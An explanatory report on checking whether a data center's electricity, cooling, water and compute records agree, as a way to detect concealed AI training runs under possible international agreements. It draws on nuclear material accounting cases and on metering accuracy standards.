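# Reconciling Power, Cooling and Compute Records to Detect Falsified Data Center Histories

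## What records does a data center leave, and why should they agree?

A data center is a building or group of buildings that houses computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. The largest new ones run artificial intelligence on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, which companies use mainly for training and inference. Training produces an AI model by passing large amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference uses a finished model to answer requests, such as a customer's question to a chatbot. Some proposals for international agreements on AI would restrict training but not inference, so an outsider may one day need to find out which of the two a facility was doing several months earlier.

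It is hard to run a large data center without leaving records. Epoch AI, a research organization that studies data centers through satellite images and permits, covers 96 AI sites with a combined capacity of 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, the power delivered to servers, network equipment and storage. The largest site draws 1,037 megawatts. A facility like that has an electricity meter at its grid connection, instruments on its cooling loops and often a water meter. Its operator also keeps logs of what the chips computed. These records all result from the same physical events, so they should agree, and a verifier, the outside party that checks the operator's account, can test whether they do.

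### From the grid connection to the outside air

*Best Practices Guide for Energy-Efficient Data Center Design* (Van Geet and Sickinger, 2024) traces how electricity reaches the equipment in a data center. The electricity arrives at around 12,000 volts or more, and transformers reduce it to the few hundred volts or less that the equipment accepts. Along the way it passes through switchgear, then an uninterruptible power supply (a bank of batteries or similar device that bridges outages), then distribution units that feed the racks. Every stage loses a little energy as heat. A modern uninterruptible power supply passes on 95% or more of the energy it receives.

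Part of the kilowatt-hour runs pumps, fans, chillers and lights rather than computers. This overhead is usually measured by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total energy a facility uses divided by the energy its IT equipment uses. Van Geet and Sickinger give a PUE of 1.6 for an average data center and below 1.1 for the most efficient. Epoch AI puts total facility power at AI sites 20–50% above IT power. At a PUE of 1.25, 800 of the original 1,000 watt-hours reach the servers. Power supplies in the servers or racks convert them to direct current at up to 92% efficiency, which leaves about 736 for the chips, memory, network parts and server fans.

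Almost all of the electricity then turns into heat. A chip computes by charging and discharging tiny capacitances billions of times a second, and the moving charge warms the material it flows through. The resulting pattern of bits holds practically no more energy than the old one did. An aluminium smelter stores part of its electricity as chemical energy in the metal it ships, but a data center ships no such product. O'Reilly's *Cooling Your Data Center*, an older handbook, puts the exception at a few watts sent down the data lines. ACEEE, an American energy-efficiency council, also writes that nearly all the electrical energy IT equipment consumes ends as heat.

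Chips fail if their heat isn't removed. In most new AI facilities, liquid flowing through metal plates mounted on the chips carries away most of the heat, and air removes the rest. The warmed liquid passes its heat to a second loop that runs to equipment outdoors. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (Zhang, Masanet and Wang, 2026) models the two common kinds of outdoor equipment. A dry cooler blows outside air across coils and uses no water. An evaporative tower sprays water over the coils, and the water carries heat away as it evaporates. On cold days, a larger share of the heat warms the passing air instead.

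### The four records and their balances

Four quantities matter here: electricity drawn, heat rejected, water consumed and computation declared. A balance is an equation stating that two or more of them must agree over some period. The first is conservation of energy applied to the whole site:

E = Q + ΔS + X

E is all the electricity that entered, from the grid and from any on-site generators. Q is the heat that the cooling equipment rejected, which engineers calculate from the coolant's flow rate and change in temperature. ΔS is the change in energy stored in batteries and as heat in the coolant and the building. X is the net energy that left by other routes, through the walls or the optical fibers. *A Closed-Loop Thermal Dynamic Model for AI Data Center Cooling Load Simulation* (2026) models heat storage by giving each part of the cooling system a thermal capacitance, so heat produced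 in one minute may leave in a later one. ΔS can be large over a few minutes, but over three months it is tiny compared with the energy that has passed through.

Water follows from heat. Evaporating a liter absorbs about 0.68 kilowatt-hours, so

W = φQ / 0.68 + D

where W is liters consumed, Q is in kilowatt-hours, φ is the share of the heat that left by evaporation, and D is water lost in other ways, chiefly what the operator drains off to stop minerals building up. The physics of evaporation is fixed, but φ depends on weather and on the operator's settings. Zhang and colleagues' model gives between 0.38 and 2.63 liters per kilowatt-hour of IT energy across climates and coolant temperatures. A site with only dry coolers has no useful water record at all.

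The third balance links electricity to computation:

E / PUE = εC + B

The left side is IT energy. C is the number of operations the chips performed, ε the average energy per operation, and B the energy that IT equipment uses whether or not it is calculating. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives the same relation for power at each instant and counts cooling in the overhead.

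Four records make six pairs, and substitution gives balances for the three pairs not yet covered. Substituting the first equation into the second relates water directly to electricity. Since Q is close to E, heat should be close to PUE × (εC + B), which then gives the expected water use. An operator who changes only one record therefore disturbs three balances.

The two sides of a balance never match exactly. The difference is called the residual, and a verifier has to judge whether measurement error could explain it. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem with plutonium and call the residual "material unaccounted for".

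### Why computation is the odd one out

Energy is conserved, and water is too, for practical purposes, so a verifier who knows how much of either entered a data center knows how much must have left or stayed. Computation is not conserved in this way, because an operation is an event that someone counts, and no physical law fixes how many operations must be performed per joule.

Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the training of the most powerful systems of that year at roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. Chip makers publish a peak rate of operations per second, but real work runs slower because chips wait for data and for one another. Utilization is the share of the peak that a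 workload achieves. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 50% is already common for training. The declared total for a job is roughly the number of chips multiplied by peak rate, utilization and running time. Compute accounting aims to show that such totals explain nearly everything a known set of chips did.

Conditions inside the chip change how much energy each operation uses. Kimpson and colleagues start from the standard formula for switching power, in which energy depends on the capacitance switched and the square of the voltage. Numbers with fewer digits need less circuitry, some data values flip more switches than others, and fetching a number from distant memory takes more energy than fetching it from nearby memory. For one older chip process, they cite a range of 0.03 to 100 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for a single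 arithmetic step or on-chip memory access. Cooling also has a small effect. Zhang and colleagues note that warmer coolant makes chips leak more current, so server power rises while PUE improves.

An electricity meter cannot separate these effects. At one picojoule each, 10²⁴ operations consume about 278 megawatt-hours, and so do half as many operations at two picojoules each. Estimating computation from energy therefore requires measuring ε for the specific work and hardware, and the estimate holds only if the operator ran the work as it was run for the measurement. This makes the link between electricity and computation much weaker than the one between electricity and heat.

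### A falsified quarter

Imagine a facility with 87,500 AI chips, each with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and an average utilization of 40%. With its share of the server and network, each chip draws 800 watts, so IT power averages 70 megawatts. PUE is 1.25, and the evaporative towers use 1.2 liters per kilowatt-hour of IT energy, close to the middle of Zhang and colleagues' range. Over 90 days, honest records would look like this:

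| Record | Where it comes from | Total for the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity drawn | Meter at the grid connection | 189,000 MWh |
| Heat rejected | Flow and temperature sensors on the cooling loops | About 189,000 MWh |
| Water consumed | Meter on the supply to the towers | About 180 million liters |
| Computation | Job logs and chip counts | 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

The operator reports that it spent the whole quarter serving customers, but a third of the computation, about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, went into training a new model. A set of records like this, which describes different work from what the facility did, is a falsified history. The operator could write it in several ways, which leave very different traces.

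Suppose the operator declares only the customer service it really provided, which comes to 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the true average of two picojoules per operation, overhead included, that work accounts for 100,800 megawatt-hours of IT energy, but the electricity record implies 151,200. The residual of 50,400 megawatt-hours is far too large to be meter error. But the operator can eliminate it by claiming that customer service is inefficient and actually uses three picojoules per operation, which only a measurement of the declared work can refute.

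The operator might instead understate its electricity use. It would then have to remove 63,000 megawatt-hours from the grid connection record, the same amount from the heat record, and about 60 million liters from the water record. The utility would still have its own copy of the electricity bills.

A data center could also leave every physical record unchanged and relabel the training as customer requests totaling the same number of FLOPs. All six balances would still close, because only the description of the work would be false. Reconciliation is good at catching quantities that don't match, so it may miss a relabeled job. To detect the lie, a verifier would have to examine the work itself, for instance by rerunning a sample of it on trusted hardware.

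### Why check afterwards, and where things stood in 2026

Operators have good reasons to refuse live monitoring of their chips, even if it seems simpler than checking records. Model weights (the trained parameters), training data and customers' messages are among their most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors read the logs of monitoring devices on site under the owner's supervision, with no live feed leaving the building. A suspicion may also arise long after the event, when an employee comes forward or an unexplained model appears, and by then old records are the main physical evidence left.

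Several recent designs collect evidence first and examine it later. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting devices on every data cable leaving a cluster to compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of all the traffic. An auditor can later demand the original data and check it against the fingerprint. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a proposal hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the operator commits to its records before the verifier draws random samples from them.

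Power and cooling records are secondary in this literature. Wasil and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a site's energy use could yield a reasonable estimate of its FLOP, though perhaps one good enough only to detect large violations. Baker and colleagues prefer to account for computation directly, because electricity has so many other uses. They still see a role for power meters, and note that a few standard ones may cover a whole data center, whereas precise readings for each chip could mean altering thousands of servers. In a footnote, they add that a verifier could check measured power against cooling equipment and heat emissions. This is close to reconciling records, but the footnote includes no calculation of how well it would work.

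Political interest grew quickly in 2026. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government for tools to slow AI development if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computation and that an independent auditor verify the figures. Its sample disclosure lists 19% for serving customers, 64% for research on new capabilities and 7% for idle time. What a verifier would have to prove depends on the rule. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) contrasts agreements that permit only inference from approved models with agreements that let training continue up to a limit, which are arguably harder to police. The imagined facility would break the first kind of rule, and would break the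 second only if its training run exceeded the limit.

The hardware is at the pilot stage. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* describes the engineering firm's trial system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and separate work on power analysis. It also describes a testbed at the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes both its successes and its failures. Analog sensors, which include power meters, were on the program at a May meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

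No treaty in force requires an operator to keep or reconcile any of these records. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, an overview on the forum LessWrong, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judged in December that the technical tools were not ready to deploy. On that view, a treaty signed now to pause training would probably mean shutting data centers down until working verification allowed them to restart.

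## How do nuclear inspectors decide that material is missing?

Nuclear safeguards are the longest-running attempt to catch false accounts by checking whether physical quantities balance. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons declare the uranium and plutonium they hold. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) audit each plant's books and take their own measurements. They look for signs of diversion, which means taking material out of its declared use, perhaps for a bomb.

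Some of this work is plain counting. If the books of a store list 1,000 cans of plutonium and only 999 are on the shelves, nobody needs statistics to see the problem. But an operator could leave every can in place and empty a few, so inspectors measure the contents of a random sample. The IAEA sets the sample size with

n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of cans, D is the number an operator would have to empty to get the amount of concern, and β is the chance of missing all of them that the inspectors accept. Suppose each can holds 2 kg and the amount of concern is 8 kg. The operator must empty four cans, and inspectors who want a 90% chance of picking at least one of those four have to measure 438.

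Inspectors can't simply count the plutonium in a reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent reactor fuel in acid and separates the plutonium out. The plutonium flows through pipes and tanks as a liquid, and some of it sticks to the equipment. Every figure in the plant's accounts therefore comes from a measurement with a small error.

### The balance and its error

For such plants, inspectors draw up a material balance over a period, usually a year:

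MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock at the start, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the stock the operator finds when it stops and measures at the end. The bracket gives the amount that should be there according to the books. MUF, or material unaccounted for, is that amount minus PE. A positive MUF is an apparent loss, and a negative one is an apparent gain.

Take a plant that starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,940 kg and ends with 310 kg. The books predict a closing stock of 360 kg, so MUF is 50 kg. Whether that should worry anyone depends on how well the plant measures. Each of the four terms has its own standard uncertainty, and if the errors are independent, their squares add:

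σ² = σ(PB)² + σ(X)² + σ(Y)² + σ(PE)²

If the plant measures receipts to 0.8% (64 kg), shipments to 0.6% (48 kg) and each stock to 3 kg, σ is about 80 kg. The two stocks contribute almost nothing to σ because the errors are squared before they are added, which gives the largest ones most of the weight. An operator who wants a tighter balance should therefore improve the measurement of receipts first, since better scales for the stocks would barely reduce σ.

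An uncertainty of 80 kg is 1% of the plutonium that passed through the plant, which matches the uncertainty the IAEA expects for plutonium reprocessing. The IAEA based its expected values on operating experience in the 1970s. They range from 0.2% for uranium enrichment to 25% for separate waste stores, where the material is in forms that are hard to measure accurately.

A MUF of 50 kg is well within one σ of zero, so it is not evidence of theft. But it is about six times the agency's "significant quantity" of plutonium, 8 kg, which is the approximate amount from which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive.

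### Errors that shrink and errors that stay

Random errors vary from reading to reading and are as likely to be high as low, so they partly cancel when an operator adds many readings together. If the 8,000 kg arrives in 400 batches of 20 kg, and each measurement has a random error of 2%, each batch is typically off by 0.4 kg. The error of the total grows only with the square root of the number of batches, so it is √400 × 0.4 = 8 kg, or 0.1% of the year's receipts.

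Systematic errors keep the same sign and size. If the instrument is calibrated 0.8% too high, it overstates every batch by 0.8%, and the total is 64 kg too high whether the material is measured in 400 batches or 40,000. The remedy is to measure a reference standard of known content and correct the instrument, but the standard has its own uncertainty, so some unknown bias always remains. The IAEA also recognizes an intermediate kind of error, which stays the same until the next recalibration and then changes.

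If the same biased scale weighs both receipts and shipments, most of the bias cancels when the operator subtracts one total from the other. The formula above would then overstate σ, because it assumes independent errors. If different instruments measure the two flows, as they must when spent fuel goes in and purified plutonium comes out, both biases remain in the material balance.

### Where the 3.3σ rule comes from

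Inspectors choose an alarm level before they see the result. If nothing is missing, material unaccounted for (MUF) follows a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of σ. About 95% of that curve lies below 1.645σ, so an alarm level set there gives a false alarm in about 5% of periods when nothing is missing.

A real loss of size L moves the whole curve up by L. To detect the loss 95% of the time, the inspectors need 95% of the moved curve to lie above the alarm level, so its center must be a further 1.645σ higher. This gives

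L = 1.645σ + 1.645σ ≈ 3.3σ

For the plant with a σ of 80 kg, the alarm level is 132 kg and the smallest reliably detectable loss is about 260 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities. An operator who took one significant quantity (8 kg) would raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 6%.

These numbers are close to those of a real plant. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, recounts a 1990 calculation by Marvin Miller of MIT for the large reprocessing plant that Japan was planning at Rokkasho. Miller used the same 1% uncertainty and arrived at 246 kg. For a time the agency accepted a looser goal based on this formula, because it knew that plants this large could not meet the 8 kg goal. It dropped the looser goal in 1991, and Lyman suspects that dropping it partly served to hide how poor the accounting was.

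Lyman also argues that inspectors should tolerate more false alarms, as airports did after the attacks of September 2001. At the example plant, allowing false alarms in 20% of periods would lower the detectable loss only to about 200 kg. A 1% false alarm rate, which the IAEA gives as typical, would raise it to about 320 kg. Halving σ would help more, because it would halve the detectable loss at any choice of rates.

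### Closing the books more often

One way to reduce σ is to shorten the period. In a month, the example plant handles about 667 kg, and a 1% error on that is 6.7 kg. Errors in measuring the opening and closing stocks matter more over a shorter period, and they bring σ to about 7.9 kg. A single month's balance can therefore reveal a sudden loss as small as about 26 kg, a tenth of the smallest loss the annual balance can reveal. Inspectors call the continuous version of this approach near-real-time accountancy. The operator keeps detailed stock and flow data up to date and estimates the contents of any equipment it cannot measure directly.

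If monthly tests were independent, twelve of them at a 5% false-alarm rate would give a 46% chance of at least one false alarm a year. To keep the rate for the whole year at 5%, inspectors have to set a higher alarm level each month, which raises the smallest sudden loss they can detect to about 34 kg.

An operator could also take 10 kg a month, which would usually stay below the monthly alarm level but add up to 120 kg in a year. Inspectors counter this with sequential tests, which look at the monthly results together. In Page's test, they subtract a small allowance from each month's MUF and add the result to a running total, which they reset to zero whenever it falls below zero. If there are only random errors, the total keeps falling back toward zero, but a steady loss larger than the allowance pushes it up over time. With an allowance of 4 kg and an alarm at 32 kg, a loss of 10 kg a month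 would typically trigger the alarm after about half a year.

A steady systematic error has the same effect as a steady theft. A 1% calibration error adds 6.7 kg to every monthly MUF in the example. Inspectors can estimate the plant's normal bias during a period when they are confident nobody is diverting material, and subtract it from later results. But an operator who knows which months will serve as the baseline can move material in and out at random during them to make the plant's normal scatter look wider than it is. Estimates from the 1980s for large plants were therefore cautious. One put the smallest detectable loss at 17 kg if it was sudden and 24 kg if it was slow, although some experts hoped to reach 8 kg.

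Material accounting detected a real leak at Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant, but only after the loss had reached more than 20 significant quantities. In 2001, the plant's operator and European inspectors had described its near-real-time system as fully operational. According to Lyman, a broken pipe later spilled 83 cubic meters of dissolved fuel, containing about 190 kg of plutonium, and eight months passed before anyone noticed. In March 2005, the accounting staff saw that the plutonium measured on arrival no longer matched the amount that should have come with the fuel. They noticed before the plant's safety staff, several of whose instruments were faulty.

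### What an alarm sets off

Most large MUFs have innocent causes, but proving this can be expensive. At a fuel fabrication plant in Tokai, Japan, plutonium powder settled in cracks and corners of the equipment, and by 1994 MUF had reached about 69 kg. The operator had built a system to measure the powder in place, but its uncertainty was about 15%, or 10 kg. Lyman explains that because of this uncertainty, even if all 69 kg was in the equipment, the agency could not rule out that a significant quantity had gone elsewhere. The agency asked the operator to cut open the sealed cabinets and recover the powder, but the operator refused until an advocacy group made the shortfall public. The operator then spent $100 million to clean out and replace equipment, and announced in late 1996 that MUF was below 10 kg.

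Explaining a shortfall on paper is easier than finding the missing material, but less convincing. In 2003, Japan admitted a cumulative shortfall of 206 kg of plutonium at its Tokai reprocessing plant, nearly 3% of all the plutonium the plant was thought to have handled since 1977. A few months later it attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to discarded fuel casings and 29 kg to radioactive decay, which left 59 kg unexplained. Lyman doubts that anyone could know these amounts so exactly, because waste and casings are among the hardest things in a plant to measure.

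Because accounting leaves such wide gaps, the agency also uses containment and surveillance. Inspectors seal containers so that they don't have to remeasure the contents at every visit, and they put cameras where material moves. They also check a plant's layout during construction. Thick radiation shielding limits the routes by which a thief could carry plutonium out, although a large reprocessing plant can have more than 1,000 pipes and lines passing through its shielding. These measures make σ harder to exploit but don't reduce it.

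An operator can hide a diversion in two ways. It can keep accurate records and take an amount small enough to pass as measurement error, which the IAEA calls diversion into MUF (material unaccounted for). Or it can falsify the records to keep MUF near zero, for instance by overstating what it shipped or discarded. Falsified records can balance perfectly, so inspectors measure some items themselves and compare the results with the operator's figures.

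### South Africa's fifteen years of records

In routine safeguards, inspectors follow a plant from year to year. They had a harder task in South Africa, which joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 after producing enriched uranium for more than a decade without full inspections. They had to use old records to find out whether the country's first declaration was complete.

The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes how a team of senior officials checked whether material was missing. South Africa first offered the operating records of its pilot enrichment plant. The team considered these insufficient and also obtained accounting, uranium flow and electricity consumption records from 1980 onward. Safeguards agreements require operators to keep records for only five years, but many of the plant's papers from as far back as the mid-1970s had survived.

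The team then drew up a balance for uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs. Enrichment neither creates nor destroys it, so all the uranium-235 in the feed must end up in the enriched product, the depleted uranium or the equipment. The team found what it called an apparent discrepancy in the balances of both the pilot plant and a larger, semi-commercial one, but the agency did not publish its size. The discrepancy probably came from errors in measuring the depleted uranium. Plant managers thought this material was nearly worthless, so they had no formal quality control program for measuring it. Because there is so much of it, even small measurement errors matter. If a plant has 100 tonnes of depleted uranium and misjudges its uranium-235 content by a hundredth of a percentage point, the balance shifts by 10 kg.

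The team compared the electricity data with plant availability, operating settings, and the registers of uranium fed in and taken out. These records agreed with one another and with the declared production over the plant's lifetime. The IAEA concluded that it had found no evidence of an incomplete inventory, allowing for the difficulty of judging fifteen years of historical data.

Outsiders were less sure. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, leaks about the inspections reached the press, and in late 1992 the African National Congress charged that the government might have hidden some of its weapon-grade uranium. *High-Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (Cochran, 1993) independently estimated the stock at 731 ± 24 kg of roughly 90% enriched uranium, enough for 12 bombs of the Hiroshima type. It also found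 an inventory difference equivalent to two more bombs, or about 120 kg at the same amount per bomb. The published version, *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (Cochran, 1994), gave production as 735 ± 53 kg, nearly the same central figure with more than twice the stated uncertainty.

In March 1993, President de Klerk announced that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them. Neither the 1991 declaration nor the agency's 1992 report had mentioned a weapons program, according to the Belfer Center at Harvard. Inspectors had visited a building in the Kalahari Desert that the air force described as a store and workshop, at a site where South Africa had drilled shafts for nuclear tests. The agency added weapons specialists to its team, according to *在南非的核查* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995), an account of the inspections by three agency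 officials. After further work on the operating records, the agency reported in September 1993 that the declared amount of highly enriched uranium was consistent with what the pilot plant could have produced.

So the declared quantities held up, even though South Africa had left out what it had used the uranium for. De Klerk's announcement revealed that omission. A balance of quantities could not have done so, just as it cannot reveal a training run that an operator has relabeled as customer service.

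### North Korean samples and Soviet power lines

North Korea accepted inspections in 1992. It declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams from damaged fuel rods. Inspectors wiped surfaces at the reprocessing plant and took samples of the plutonium and the waste.

These samples could be dated because plutonium-241 decays into americium-241, with a half-life of about 14 years, and reprocessing removes the americium. The amount that has built up since then gives the date of the last separation. The samples pointed to separations in several different years. The plutonium traces in the waste also should have matched the declared product if both came from the same batch of fuel, but they did not.

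The inspectors could thus show that the declaration was false without knowing how much plutonium was missing. Estimates ranged from grams to enough for one or two bombs. To narrow the range, the agency asked in early 1993 to examine two sites it suspected of holding undeclared waste. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. In 1994, it unloaded the fuel from its reactor in a way that kept inspectors from working out how long each rod had been inside, which destroyed the best remaining record of past plutonium production. The discrepancy has never been technically resolved.

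American intelligence had even less information when it tried to estimate Soviet uranium enrichment in the 1950s. The Soviet Union had declared nothing, so there was no account to test. But its plants used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers and needs enormous amounts of electricity. In 1958, a Soviet magazine printed a photograph of a control room for the power grid in the Urals. CIA analysts used it, along with other scraps of published information, to reconstruct the network and estimate how much power reached the enrichment plant near Sverdlovsk. They then estimated the plant's output by dividing that figure by the electricity needed per unit of enrichment.

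An analyst can estimate an enrichment plant's capacity by dividing its power supply by the electricity needed per unit of enrichment, but only if they know which technology the plant uses. During the 1960s, the Soviet Union began replacing diffusion with centrifuges, which need only a few percent as much electricity for the same enrichment, and it kept the change secret for decades. Anyone who still used the diffusion figure for a converted plant would have underestimated its capacity many times over, even if they knew its power supply exactly. Similarly, a verifier who overestimates a data center's energy per operation will underestimate how much computation took place.

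### A balance with nothing to recount

The same statistics apply to data centers. A verifier can calculate σ for a balance of electricity and heat, or of electricity and computation, and use it to set an alarm level. Multiplying σ by 3.3 and converting the result into operations gives the minimum detectable run, which is the smallest concealed training run that the test would reliably catch. The distinction between random and systematic error matters even more here, because electricity and flow meters take readings every few minutes, so over a quarter their random errors almost entirely average out while their calibration errors remain.

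Nuclear inspectors also compare the amount recorded as shipped from one plant with the amount measured on arrival at the next, as the staff at Thorp did. At a data center, a verifier could compare the utility's meter readings with the operator's own. A false entry is harder to sustain when another party with different interests has measured the same quantity. The South African case shows why an agreement on AI would have to specify how long operators and utilities must keep their raw readings and calibration certificates, since a verifier cannot rely on those records surviving by chance.

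Accounting for compute would also need an equivalent of the significant quantity, which is 8 kg for plutonium. That figure is based on how much plutonium a bomb takes, which changes slowly. A limit on training would be a number of operations chosen by negotiators, and developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that such a threshold would need updating for this reason. If negotiators lower it, a balance that was precise enough to detect the old amount may not be precise enough to detect the new one.

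Baker argues that, with enough preparation, the main problems of verifying AI agreements would be no worse than those managed in nuclear arms control. That preparation includes secure ways of inspecting chips and a limited first system that states can expand later. But the same review shows a limit of accounting, since earlier nuclear safeguards concentrated on declared plants and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Likewise, a verifier who closes the balance of one data center learns nothing about another that the operator has hidden.

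Another difference is that uranium and plutonium are rare and radioactive, and they still exist after someone diverts them. When the Tokai fuel plant's accounts didn't balance, workers could open the equipment and recover the missing powder. Nuclear plants also reset their books with a physical inventory each year, so an old mistake need not persist.

A verifier cannot remeasure a data center's past activity in this way, because the electricity, heat and water are gone and the operations left no stock behind. In the material balance, PB and PE are close to zero, so only the flows X and Y remain. Inspectors can still count the chips, much as they count cans of plutonium, and the count limits how much computation was possible. A saved model or a stored log may show what some of the chips were doing. But if a meter read 2% low for three months last spring, the verifier can only test the meter,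 if it is still installed, and try to work out whether it had the same error then.

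## How accurately can electricity be followed from the grid to the chips?

Over any period, the electricity that enters a data center must equal what its equipment uses, loses or stores:

grid supply + on-site generation = IT energy + cooling + conversion losses + net battery charging + other uses

The left side is E from the earlier balances, minus any electricity the site sells back to the grid. The imagined facility drew 189,000 megawatt-hours in its quarter. A plausible breakdown is 151,200 for IT equipment, 27,000 for cooling, 9,500 for conversion losses and 1,300 for lights, offices and similar uses, with no net change in the batteries' charge.

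Power reaches the chips through a branching tree of switchboards. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes the tree at a 150-megawatt Meta site with about 83,000 Nvidia GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common AI chips). Sixty main switchboards can each carry about 3 megawatts, of which planners allot 2.7 to IT equipment and 0.3 to cooling and other machinery. They feed smaller switchboards, which feed panels limited to 197.5 kilowatts each, enough for about four racks of GPUs.

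A meter at any branching point should read the sum of the meters below it, plus the losses in between. *Practical Considerations for Metering and Power Usage Effectiveness*, a US guide, lists this "sum-checking" among the steps for putting data center meters into service. A verifier could repeat the check on archived readings, and a mismatch would narrow the search to one part of the building.

### The meter at the grid connection

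A revenue meter is a meter accurate enough for billing. NEMA's *American National Standard for Electricity Meters* (2015) defines accuracy classes 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The class number is roughly the permitted error as a percentage of the reading at normal loads. A 2024 standard has since revised the 2015 standard, according to a later update to Kelechava's blog post *ANSI C12.20-2015* (2017).

No meter can take the full voltage and current of a large supply directly, so a voltage transformer and a current transformer first reduce them in fixed proportions. The meter multiplies the two reduced values and adds up the result over time, so an error in either transformer causes an error in the energy total. Continental Control Systems' *Metering System Accuracy* (2017), a manufacturer's technical note, warns that a current transformer can meet the American standard for current transformers while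 the complete installation fails the standard for meters.

The UK government's *Private Network Technical System Requirements* (2017) limit the error of each part and of the whole installation for certain subsidized generators. The ratings are in megavolt-amperes (MVA), which are close to megawatts for a data center.

| Circuit rating | Current transformer | Voltage transformer | Meter | Three parts combined | Overall limit |
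|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100 MVA | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.35% | 0.5% |
| Up to 100 MVA | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.73% | 1.0% |
| Up to 10 MVA | 0.5% | 1% | 1% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The "combined" column gives the square root of the sum of the squares of the three errors, which is correct if the errors are independent. If all three errors on the largest circuits reached their limits in the same direction, the total would be 0.6%. A limit is wider than a standard uncertainty (σ). If the true error is equally likely to lie anywhere within ±0.5%, σ is 0.5%/√3, or about 0.29%, which is 550 megawatt-hours over the example quarter.

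These limits apply when the current is between 10% and 120% of its rated value. Below 5%, the limit on the largest circuits rises to 1.5%, so readings are less accurate at a new site with few of its chips installed. The limits also loosen when current and voltage peak at different moments, because a small timing error in a transformer then changes the calculated power. Modern server power supplies keep the peaks close together, so the tighter limits usually apply to a data center.

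A second meter is a good check only if it has its own current transformers. On the largest circuits, the UK government requires one set of current transformers for the main meter alone and another for the check meter. On smaller circuits the two meters may share a set, so an error in those transformers would affect both readings equally, and comparing them would not reveal it.

Mistakes can cause larger errors than any of these tolerances. Someone has to program the transformer's ratio into the meter, and entering 2,000:5 for a 2,500:5 transformer makes every reading 20% low. The rules also let a meter stay in service for ten years after its last calibration, so the latest certificate may be a poor guide to its error during the period being checked.

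Some sites run their own gas turbines or solar panels. The grid meter doesn't measure this electricity, so the turbines and panels need meters too. The UK rules require metering of both the electricity a plant generates and the electricity it uses itself. If the operator owns the turbines, there is no outside supplier's electricity bill to compare with its figure. Gas invoices give a rougher check, since the output per unit of fuel depends on the turbine's efficiency. If turbines supplied 30% of the example site's electricity and the verifier could estimate their output only to within 3%, that alone would add an uncertainty of 1,700 megawatt-hours, three times that of the grid meter.

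### Cooling, conversion losses and batteries

Many operators publish PUE, and dividing total electricity by PUE gives IT energy. The result is less accurate when the PUE and the electricity data cover different periods. Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption* lists a PUE of 1.09 for its whole fleet, but the PUE of its site in Storey County, Nevada, rose from 1.09 in the first quarter of 2025 to 1.22 in the third. A verifier who divided the site's third-quarter electricity by its annual PUE of 1.14 would overstate IT energy by 7%.

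Published figures can also contain honest errors. In 2012, Google found miscalculations in results it had just posted and raised its highest quarterly site figure from 1.18 to 1.25, which lowers the implied IT energy by almost 6%. The boundary between IT and cooling can also vary. At the Meta site, cooling units stand beside the GPU racks and draw from the same panels, so a panel meter counts their fans and pumps along with the computers. The underlying meter readings and a wiring diagram are therefore more useful to a verifier than a ratio.

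Conversion losses are hard to measure accurately because they are a small difference between two large numbers. In the example, the uninterruptible power supplies take in about 159,000 megawatt-hours and pass on 151,000, a loss of 8,000. If the meters on each side have a σ of 0.5%, the loss has a σ of 1,100 megawatt-hours, or 14%.

If nobody metered the power entering and leaving the backup equipment, the verifier has to estimate the loss from the manufacturer's stated efficiency. Traber, Greenberg and colleagues caution in *M&V Guidelines* (2025), written for the US Department of Energy, that manufacturers typically quote efficiency for one standard operating condition, which often misrepresents long-term performance. Backup equipment commonly runs well below full load, where its efficiency differs. An error of one percentage point in the efficiency shifts the example balance by about 1,600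 megawatt-hours.

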